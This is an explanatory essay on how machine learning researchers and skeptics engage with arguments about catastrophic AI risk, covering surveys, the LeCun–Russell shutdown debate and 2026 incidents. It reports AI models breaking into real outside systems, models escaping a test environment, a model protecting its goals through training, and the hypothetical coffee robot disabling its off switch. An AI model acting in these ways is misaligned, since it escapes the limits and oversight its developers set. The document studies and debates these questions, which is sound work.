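Peer review has also missed errors on the skeptical side. One peer-reviewed paper groups Andreessen with the people who promote fears of existential risk, although he is one of their best-known opponents. It also misnames AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, as "Aleph Alpha", which is a German AI company.

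Much of this skeptical work had help from people who take the risk seriously. Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* for comment as part of a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction. When a reader objected that his models left out the actions at issue, Gallow replied that he was trying to prove things about every decision an agent might face, not about one model. Thorstad's article began as a working paper at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which also published a summary by Riley Harris. The paper by Southan, Ward and Semler came partly from a project at the same institute.

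### Where influential dismissals appeared

Public dismissals can also receive formal replies. In *Big bang, low bar*, published in *Royal Society Open Science*, Price (2024) answered the *Nature* editorial. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price thinks an acceptable risk of extinction would have to be lower still. In his view, *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be so sure the danger was negligible. He also criticised them for questioning scientists' motives.

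Price co-founded a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge, so he is not neutral either. One objection to his view is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a disaster. He replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, but this answers the objection only if those estimates deserve some trust.

| Dismissal | Venue | Peer-reviewed? | Published reply |
|---|---|---|---|
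| Schmidt, 2016: people would switch it off | Remarks in the press | No | Swoboda and colleagues |
| Pinker, 2018: don't build a doomsday computer | Popular book | No | Swoboda and colleagues |
| *Nature*, 2023: doomsday talk is a distraction | Editorial | No | Price |
| Andreessen, 2023: AI has no motives of its own | Online essay | No | Reconstruction in *Why They Disagree* |
| Richards and co-authors, 2023: AI would depend on people | *Noema* | No | Swoboda and colleagues |
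| Hanna and Bender, 2023: focus on real harms | *Scientific American* | No | Hoes and Gilardi, on distraction |
| Müller and Cannon, 2021: the standard argument is invalid | *Ratio* | Yes | Häggström (preprint) and Dung |
| Thorstad, 2024: explosive growth lacks support | *Philosophical Studies* | Yes | None known |
| Gallow, 2024: convergence is weak evidence of catastrophe | *Philosophical Studies* | Yes | Forum comments on the draft |
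| van Rooij and colleagues, 2024: human-like AI is intractable | *Computational Brain & Behavior* | Yes | Guerzhoy (preprint) |

In this selection of ten, which is not a random sample, the peer-reviewed papers claim noticeably less than the public statements. None of the four papers argues that catastrophic risk as a whole is negligible, and Müller and Cannon say explicitly that badly designed or badly used AI could still do very significant damage.

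Public skeptics show little sign of relying on this literature. Most of the public statements in the table came too early to cite Thorstad or Gallow, and people rarely give references in interviews. But in 2024 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the newspaper *El País* that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. This is close to Müller and Cannon's position, which Häggström had answered in print three years earlier. Longer skeptical work exists outside journals, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

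### An unreviewed claim and the events of 2026

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a preprint dated 30 November 2025 and labelled as under review, argues that after sixty years of waiting there is still no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no "intractable lethal misalignment". Its section on self-improvement does not cite Thorstad, who had already examined the same question, an omission reviewers might have caught.

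One of its main graphs is presented as evidence that AI progress has been smooth, with no sudden acceleration. El Louadi did not plot measured performance, but used an established formula to calculate how much AI systems should have improved given the growth in computing power. The formula produces a smooth curve, so the graph could not have shown a sudden acceleration even if one had occurred. A second graph shows yearly gains on a standard test, MMLU, shrinking from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. The gains had to shrink because the best models were already close to 90 per cent and the maximum score is 100.

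The claim that no precursor has appeared is also out of date. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four tests in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to hide it. In October the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that another model, GLM-5.3, occasionally considered, without prompting, how its actions in training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, which resembles the goal preservation Häggström describes.

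There are also early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario is one of El Louadi's main targets, estimated that AI was already accelerating research at one laboratory.

None of this was lethal, and AI that speeds up human researchers is not yet the self-sustaining process that El Louadi says is missing. His claim holds if it means only that the full process has not occurred. But that claim gives little reassurance, because the first clear case of "intractable lethal misalignment" could be the catastrophe itself.

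### What position paper tracks now offer

Skeptics in machine learning once had a good excuse for not publishing their case at conferences, because position papers were at a disadvantage there. ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024 and NeurIPS did the same in 2025, and an argument that extinction from AI is not a serious concern would fit either track.

NeurIPS (2026), in *What's new for the Position Paper Track at NeurIPS 2026*, announced stricter criteria for the track's second year. Authors must support their position with evidence, and reviewers are to give more weight to the quality of the argument, not just to whether it will start a discussion. Authors can also discuss their paper with the reviewers, which they could not do in the first year. One example topic is whether deploying AI agents is harming society.

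The track has had problems. About 35 per cent of reviewers were unresponsive in 2025, which delayed decisions and made some authors miss deadlines elsewhere. Many people also thought it was biased against technical topics, so NeurIPS now recruits reviewers from a pool shared with its other tracks. But conference researchers who doubt catastrophic risk now have a reviewed venue that their colleagues read.

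### Warnings that have not been reviewed

The same test applies to arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, probably the most influential statement of the risk, is a book, and *AI 2027* appeared on its authors' website. Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon is a preprint. Bareis and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominated the debate.

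Studies of the skeptics have the same weakness. When the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy released a preprint on AI risk skepticism, readers of LessWrong criticised its rhetoric as biased. One of them objected, in *Roman Yampolskiy posted a preprint for "AI Risk Skepticism". Here's the abstract*, that the preprint treated the scientific consensus as evidence against some opponents but dismissed researchers' consensus when it disagreed with Yampolskiy.

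Some philosophers who warn of the risk do submit to formal criticism. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne questioned whether people will manage to give powerful AI systems human values. A journal then published several critics' responses and a detailed reply to each.

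## Whether machine learning researchers know the arguments they reject

The argument from standing assumes that criticism has reached the question of catastrophic risk. That requires researchers to have encountered the criticism and to have somewhere to publish replies. Exposure here means having encountered a criticism in a form its proponents would accept. Someone who knows about AI risk only from the *Terminator* films lacks exposure, because the usual argument for AI risk does not depend on machines hating people.

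Uptake begins with stating the criticism correctly, which researchers can't do if they know only a caricature of it. Researchers who understand an argument, such as instrumental convergence, may still think it is wrong. Not every researcher needs to know the arguments, because a community can respond to criticism through some of its members. But researchers who publicly dismiss the risk are judging the arguments for it, so it matters whether they know them.

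### A survey of what researchers have heard of

The most direct evidence comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey by Severin Field. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Around ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme through which Field did the work.

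Field asked how well respondents knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. The options were "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". The table shows the share who chose one of the first two.

| Concept | Rough meaning | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
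| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different final goals lead to similar subgoals | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Building AI to pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which computers learn from data | 0% | 0% |
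| Logistic regression | A simple way to predict yes-or-no outcomes | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | Diagrams of how variables depend on one another | 41% | 44% |

Only 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well, and another 16 per cent knew a little about it. Field understates this familiarity in the abstract of the January 2025 preprint, writing that only 21 per cent had *heard* of the concept. The true share is at least 37 per cent, and probably higher, because the other 63 per cent includes people who knew only the name. Even so, most respondents could not have explained this central step in the argument for catastrophic risk, at least under its usual name.

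Field also asked whether respondents agreed with nine statements about AI. Forty-three per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

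### Whether unfamiliarity causes skepticism

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety rather than disagreeing with it. The main evidence is that people who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to say that the risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

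These numbers do not support Field's description of the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern as strong. Another correlation of the same size in the paper has a p-value of 0.038, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05, and Field examined dozens of pairs of answers. Familiarity with the alignment problem had a correlation of only −0.10 with saying that the risks are overstated. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had almost no correlation (0.09) with thinking that researchers should be concerned.

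The safety researchers may also account for much of the correlation. Asked on a five-point scale whether they agreed that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics, and they knew the safety concepts much better than anyone else. In a sample this small, ten people at one extreme on both questions can produce a correlation even if familiarity makes no difference among everyone else. Field does not report the correlation without them.

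If the relationship is real, the causation could also run the other way. People already worried about AI have a reason to read about its risks, and they will learn the terms as they do so. A researcher who thinks the danger is remote has little reason to look up "scalable oversight".

Knowing a term is also different from knowing an argument. Of all respondents, 43 per cent had at most heard the name of empirical risk minimisation, even though it describes how developers train most machine learning models. Many of them probably use the idea regularly without the label. Similarly, 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although far fewer knew the term "instrumental convergence" well. A person can also recognise the term but wrongly think the argument requires machines to fear death. A better survey would ask respondents to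 explain the argument and have its proponents judge the explanations.

To test the effect of reading an argument, Field gave each respondent one of four short passages at random, then had them rate the nine statements again. One passage was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who warns about the risk. Another came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes very rapid progress in the near future. The third, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, was mostly about other technologies. The fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

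If unfamiliarity were the main cause of skepticism, the passages about risk should have made readers more concerned than the news article did. Views moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and the passages had similar effects. This is only weak evidence against the explanation. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. Researchers would also expect to need much more than a few minutes of reading before judging a technical claim in their own area.

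Field's survey gives good reason to think that many researchers have had little exposure to the arguments, but much weaker reason to think that exposure would change their minds. The first finding alone weakens the argument from standing, because a researcher's dismissal of arguments they have not examined is weak evidence that those arguments are wrong.

### Misunderstandings in both directions

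The safety researchers in Field's sample were somewhat less familiar than other respondents with the machine learning concepts, especially harder ones such as Markov random fields. There were few of them, and most came from one fellowship, so this may not be true of safety researchers generally. But machine learning researchers have long suspected that people who worry about AI do not understand it.

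Katja Grace, who leads the forecasting group AI Impacts, asked researchers about this suspicion in a 2016 survey. Grace (2017) reports that most of the 118 who answered thought people's concerns about future risks from AI rested largely on misunderstandings of AI research. When she asked what the misunderstandings were, 74 people replied. Many of their answers amounted to the complaint that impressive demonstrations mislead people about how narrow AI systems are. In these respondents' view, the systems could do little beyond the examples people saw, often failed at slight variations on them, and needed very well specified problems. They thought human-level machines were extremely far off because nobody knew how to build general AI.

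Grace accepted part of this criticism and concluded that general AI was probably further away than she had thought. This is an example of what Longino calls uptake, by someone worried about AI risk. Progress since then suggests that she may have revised her estimate too much.

Grace also had a weak impression that the researchers had misread the disagreement. In her experience, they often assumed that nobody should worry about a danger decades before it arrives, so they thought anyone who was worried must expect dangerous AI soon. But many worried people agreed that it was decades away and thought the work should start early. If she is right, the researchers were refuting a forecast that many of their critics had not made.

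In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts, presenting them with standard arguments for existential risk and asking what they thought. This avoids part of the exposure problem, because everyone had heard some version of the case before responding. Field later used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts, and turned the most common ones into the survey's nine statements. These objections included the claims that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI and that future systems will be tools without goals of their own. Some researchers evidently still held these views after hearing the argument, so lack of exposure cannot fully explain skepticism.

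Gates also found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material written by and for people in their field over more philosophical writing. Much of the case for catastrophic risk first appeared in philosophical books and online essays, so its proponents are partly responsible for how few researchers have read it.

### What conference authors say about the risk

Field's sample is too small to establish what the community as a whole believes. AI Impacts has run much larger surveys, and the latest with published results took place in October 2023. It wrote to about 20,000 authors from one journal and five major conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About 15 per cent, or 2,778 people, responded. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon".

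*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey in which every respondent estimated the chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have an extremely bad long-run effect, "e.g. human extinction". Each respondent also answered one of three more specific questions, assigned at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

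| Outcome | Respondents | Median estimate | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The wording clearly affects the estimates. Losing control of AI is only one way in which it could cause extinction, so the last outcome cannot be more likely than the second, yet respondents gave it higher estimates. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a mechanism seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. Ezra Karger and colleagues found a larger effect. One group in their study first saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then gave its estimates as "1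 in X". Its probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that this result has appeared only once, and that someone who means a tiny probability would be more likely to enter 0 or 1 per cent than 5.

Researchers also disagree more widely than the medians suggest. On the general extinction question, the middle 90 per cent of their estimates ran from 0 to 70 per cent, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. An outsider who asks a chatbot may therefore wrongly conclude that experts agree.

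Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, especially as AI Impacts has links to the AI safety community. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as for all respondents.

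This last result also bears on Field's explanation. If ignorance of the arguments were a major cause of skepticism, people who had barely considered the subject should have given clearly lower estimates than those who had thought about it a lot. Their estimates were similar or somewhat lower, which fits the weak relationship that Field found.

But a number from someone who has barely considered the question is little more than a guess. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. His complaint is fair if people treat the median as a measurement of the risk. AI Impacts says the forecasts are not very reliable, and defends the survey mainly as a way to find out whether AI researchers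 are as unconcerned as many people had assumed.

Another question in the survey did specify an argument, giving respondents a summary of Russell's warning that a highly capable system may carry out a request to the letter and still produce a result nobody wanted. In 2023, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents generally did not think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems. For many researchers, then, the disagreement is about priorities rather than whether the danger makes sense.

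### Whether the field denies the risk

The argument from standing also requires that the community on the whole deny the risk. The best evidence that it does comes from a 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues describe. In that survey, 64 per cent disagreed and 36 per cent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, and ChatGPT was then either very new or not yet released.

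A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers seems to point the same way. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam analyses 3,718 answers to the survey's open question "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, compared with 10.6 per cent for malicious use and 8.8 per cent for misinformation. A further 4.0 per cent mentioned alignment and control. Karanam concludes that extinction is not what worries most researchers.

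This is compatible with the AI Impacts results. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. An open question shows which risks people think of first, not what they would say about a particular risk if asked directly. Neither kind of answer shows that they consider the risk of extinction negligible. AI Impacts also points out that the London survey had a response rate of only 4 per cent, though AI Impacts runs a rival survey and so is not a neutral judge.

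More recent evidence makes it harder to believe that researchers generally deny the risks of AI. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The statement does not mention extinction, and it cannot show how common this view is because its signatories were self-selected. In a new survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

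The premise that the field denies catastrophic risk is therefore false, at least for the conference authors whom AI Impacts surveyed. Skeptics could defend the weaker premise that most researchers think a catastrophe is unlikely, which the surveys support. But an outsider who deferred to the typical conference author would then accept about a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something comparable, which is far from negligible. Skeptics could instead dismiss the survey answers as uninformed guesses, but then the field would have no considered view for outsiders to defer to.

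## How prominent skeptics answer specific counterarguments

Surveys can show what researchers believe, but not how a particular skeptic responds to a critic's specific objection. Several well-known skeptics have had such exchanges, and LeCun's go back to at least 2019.

### A scale of uptake

A response to an objection can reach one of four levels. The table illustrates them with invented replies to an objection based on instrumental convergence, that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off.

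| Level | What the skeptic does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Repeats the original claim or says nothing | "Machines have no survival instinct." |
| Acknowledged | Mentions the objection but misstates it, mocks it or discusses the critic's motives | "People who say that are selling fear." |
| Answered | States the objection in a form the critic would accept, then gives a reason against it | "A machine with a fixed goal would have that reason, but a penalty for resisting could outweigh it." |
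| Revised | Changes the claim or names evidence that would change it | "If a system resisted shutdown in a fair test, I would think again." |

Answering a criticism and revising a view in response to it both count as uptake. Someone with a good answer doesn't need to revise their view, and people can revise a true belief into a false one. The scale therefore measures how responsive people are, not whether they are right.

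How prominent skeptics answer counterarguments is also a poor test of a whole field. Famous people are not a representative sample of skeptics, and they receive far more objections than they can answer, so their silence may only mean they lacked time. Much of the record comes from social media, which rewards short and combative replies. Uptake is a standard for communities, so one skeptic's silence matters less if a colleague has answered.

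### LeCun, Russell and the coffee robot

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. The two went together in human evolution because intelligence helped our ancestors gain status and reproduce. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun conclude that an AI would not want to take over the world.

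When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, a reader raised instrumental convergence as an objection. Stuart Russell then put the objection in mathematical form. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human who might switch it off, and a button that lets the robot disable the human. Suppose the reward is 1 and the human switches the robot off first with probability *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody programmed the robot with hatred or fear.

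Bengio asked LeCun what he made of this. According to the transcript in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun restated the argument accurately and gave five replies:

- The robot's reason to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee.
- Only very foolish designers would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
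- Designers could add terms to the goal when unexpected problems appeared.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power.

In Russell's example, a safeguard would be a penalty *c* for pressing the button, which reduces the expected reward for pressing to 1 − *c*. The robot then leaves the human alone whenever *c* is greater than *p*. If *p* is 1 per cent and *c* is 0.05, the expected reward is 0.99 for leaving the human alone and 0.95 for pressing the button.

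The underlying dispute was whether designers could foresee every harmful shortcut that needs a penalty. Zador argued that attacking people would rarely be a robot's best plan, because they might retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

LeCun's reply is a substantial answer, but it differs from his argument in the article, which was that an AI would not seek power because it has no instinct to do so. On Facebook, he granted that a badly designed machine might behave dangerously and said that people would design it well. He did not acknowledge the change, though he added that subgoals of this kind are much weaker than built-in drives.

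Later in the thread, LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, since a company had put the wrong goal into a very powerful system. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because people had noticed the side effects and corrected them. He then listed points he thought they might agree on, including that nobody can predict all the consequences of fixed incentives and that goals must therefore be changeable. He suggested that they still disagreed about how likely people are to accidentally build a system that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and has goals they cannot change. In the last reply in the transcript, Bengio said that mistakes do more harm as systems become more powerful, which leaves less time to correct them.

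Some points on both sides went unanswered. LeCun proposed that powerful AI systems could set the goals of other AI systems, much as one neural network can judge another's output during training. Bengio objected that such judges tend to be biased, and LeCun did not respond in the transcript. Russell did not seriously address the idea of defensive machines. He only called Zador's version terrifying and joked that the National Rifle Association would approve.

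### The exchange with Yudkowsky

In April 2023 LeCun argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that societies already know how to control superhuman entities, because corporate law controls companies. Yudkowsky replied that companies are not superhuman in the relevant sense. He doubted that all of Meta's employees together exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance. If so, laws that restrain groups of people may not restrain something that can outthink all of them. LeCun does not appear to have answered this specific objection to his analogy.

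LeCun also wrote that, at worst, nobody would find a way to make such systems safe, and so nobody would deploy them. This is true only if people recognise the danger in time and every developer then holds back. Neither man examined those assumptions. Instead, LeCun accused Yudkowsky of making young people depressed, and Yudkowsky retorted that LeCun worked for Facebook. Neither accusation bears on whether AI is dangerous. By the standard of the 2019 thread, LeCun mostly acknowledged Yudkowsky's objections without answering them.

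That June, LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. At a Meta event the same week, he reasoned that people are "not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems they have not thoroughly tested in sandboxes, which are environments isolated from the outside world (Fortune, 2023).

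### Whether built-in objectives would make AI safe

LeCun has also proposed a technical solution. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes an AI with an "intrinsic cost module", a fixed component that measures the system's discomfort, which is like pain or hunger in an animal. The system plans its actions to keep this discomfort low. Designers could make the system comfortable when people nearby are happy, which LeCun expects to produce something like empathy.

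In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argued that nobody knows how to write such a module. Some of the drives LeCun suggested would give the system reasons to seek control. For instance, a robot that dislikes having a low battery benefits from making sure people cannot refuse to recharge it.

The drives meant to produce kindness could also go wrong. Suppose developers train a network on people's ratings of how happy the humans in video clips look, then install it in the module. A system that strapped people into beds and kept them on heroin, so that they constantly praised it, might get a perfect score. The network would have to score situations unlike those in its training data, and the system's planning would tend to seek out the ones the network scores too favourably. Byrnes thinks the second network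 in LeCun's design, which predicts future discomfort, has the same weakness.

Byrnes admitted that he had to guess what LeCun intended, because the paper contains so little on the subject, and he invited LeCun to explain. LeCun is not known to have replied publicly, but readers of the forum where Byrnes published did respond. One pointed out that the module would receive the system's internal description of the world, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might ease one of the problems without removing it. Another post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggested changes to LeCun's design that might meet the objection. The criticism therefore received some uptake on an AI safety forum, but this shows little about LeCun's own research community.

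LeCun returned to the idea in August 2025, after Hinton suggested giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. LeCun wrote on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years, and he named submission to humans and empathy as the most important built-in objectives. His post did not address Byrnes's earlier question about how to write such objectives so that they work in unfamiliar situations.

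### Mitchell on common sense

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell asks what would happen if a superintelligent system had the job of restoring carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decided the solution was to get rid of people. That autumn, Melanie Mitchell objected in the *New York Times* that such stories assume a machine could be superintelligent and yet lack basic common sense about what people want.

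In his book, Russell had already answered a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He argued that a machine may know its plan causes problems for people, but has no reason to avoid those problems if the goal people gave it leaves them out.

Mitchell addressed this kind of answer in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. She argued that reasoning, emotions, desires and common sense depend on one another in human intelligence, and that there is no evidence from psychology or neuroscience that pure rationality can exist separately. If machine intelligence is like this too, a system with superhuman understanding might also have recognisably human values. In a 2022 essay for *Quanta*, she doubted that Russell's own proposal, in which machines learn what people want by observing them, could capture ideas as complex as kindness.

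These responses count as answers, but their evidence comes from humans, whose intelligence and values evolved together. Other challenges to the orthogonality thesis share this weakness. Mitchell defended the same view in *El País* in 2024, and she does not seem to have said what a machine would have to do to change her mind.

### Ng's conversations with Hinton and Bengio

Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, implying that it was far too early to work on the danger. Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that if people were already working on a plan to move the human race to Mars, it would be sensible to ask what everyone would breathe when they arrived.

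Ng does not seem to have answered this directly. But in June 2023, unusually for a prominent skeptic, he publicly asked people to explain how AI could lead to extinction, and then published accounts of his conversations with Hinton and Bengio. He and Hinton agreed that current AI models understand the world, and that AI scientists should try to reach a rough consensus on risks, as climate scientists have.

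A few months later Ng told a newspaper that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Hinton replied on X that his own case did not fit this theory, since he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Ng answered that he had not alleged a conspiracy and did not doubt Hinton's sincerity. His concern was that exaggerated fears were discouraging students and encouraging bad regulation. Ng's answer settled the question of Hinton's motives but did not address Hinton's reasons for expecting danger.

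In his newsletter that December, Ng complained that the scenarios people had given him were vague and amounted to saying that extinction could happen. He also described an experiment much like Russell's climate example. He gave GPT-4 a function that would supposedly start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that humans cause most of them. Ng tried many times, but GPT-4 never used the function and instead suggested measures such as a publicity campaign.

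The result supports Mitchell's view, at least for that model. Ng deserves credit for turning a disagreement about hypothetical machines into a test that anyone could repeat. But he did not say in advance whether he would have changed his mind if GPT-4 had started the war. The test also provides little evidence about more capable systems, or about models that work for hours on a difficult task.

### People who changed their minds

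Hinton had long expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away, or even further. In 2023 he left Google and said he no longer thought so. One reason was that copies of a digital model can learn from different data and then directly share everything they learned, while people can share knowledge only slowly, through language. He had also begun to suspect that artificial networks learn by a better method than the brain does. This is a clear revision, because Hinton stated both his earlier view and his reasons for changing it.

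In the 2019 debate, Bengio wrote that machines of the kind Russell described were "not for tomorrow", although he thought it was not too early to start thinking about the problem. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he shortened his forecast for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

Bengio then published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* in July 2024, answering the main objections to his new position. He told people who expect companies to build only well-behaved AI that profit and public safety often conflict, as they did with fossil fuels. He told those who think human-level AI is decades away that new laws and treaties also take a long time. Some skeptics compare the case for caution to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward justifies acting on a tiny probability. Like Price, Bengio replied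 that the probabilities are not tiny, and he added that the losses need not be infinite. Because he answered types of argument and not particular people, any skeptic can say that he missed their version.

Hinton and Bengio both revised their views mainly because AI progressed faster than they had expected. A skeptic who already expected rapid progress, and who doubts the risk because of AI's likely motives or safeguards, can accept most of their reasons without becoming more worried.

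There has also been some movement in the other direction. Hinton said in 2025 that his idea of maternal instincts had made him more hopeful. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Bengio had become more optimistic about a technical solution, which his nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to develop. He warned that the wrong people could use even a safe method for political purposes, and in November he told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that society was heading for serious trouble. Neither man concluded that there was no problem, and few people of comparable fame seem to have gone from warning about extinction to dismissing it. However, journalists are more likely to report a scientist's alarm than relief, so this may be weak evidence about researchers in general.

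### LeCun on the models of 2026

LeCun left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop an alternative to large language models. His recent comments on AI risk are often about other people's motives. When Anthropic reported a largely automated cyberattack in late 2025, he accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to get rules that would harm open models (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*). In April 2026, NewsX reported that he called the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find security flaws in major operating systems, "BS from self-delusion". A month later he repeated his point about depressed students and added that chief executives benefit from making their products seem powerful (Angelo, 2026, *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*).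 He may be right about some of these motives, but he also has a commercial interest in the limits of language models, and neither interest shows who is right about the risks.

His claims about capability are easier to check. In June he told an audience in Paris that language models offer no path to human-level intelligence and that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. The second claim has a date, so events can prove it wrong. In the same talk he described language models as a way to spread knowledge rather than generate it. By October he was making an exception for mathematics and software development. He said in Seoul that in other fields current AI merely replays what humanity already knows, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. This clarification is at least useful, because software skills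 were central to that year's most serious incidents.

### The skeptical reading of the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three break-ins by Claude models, which it assessed along with a fourth in September. Asked about the recent incidents, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He argued that the agents had done what people asked and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

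Much of LeCun's description is reasonable. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) gave a similar explanation, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a computer and find hidden information, and testers had switched off the usual safeguards. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals of their own. LeCun's description fits the OpenAI incident less well, because those models got out through a previously unknown vulnerability, while Anthropic's models found an open connection.

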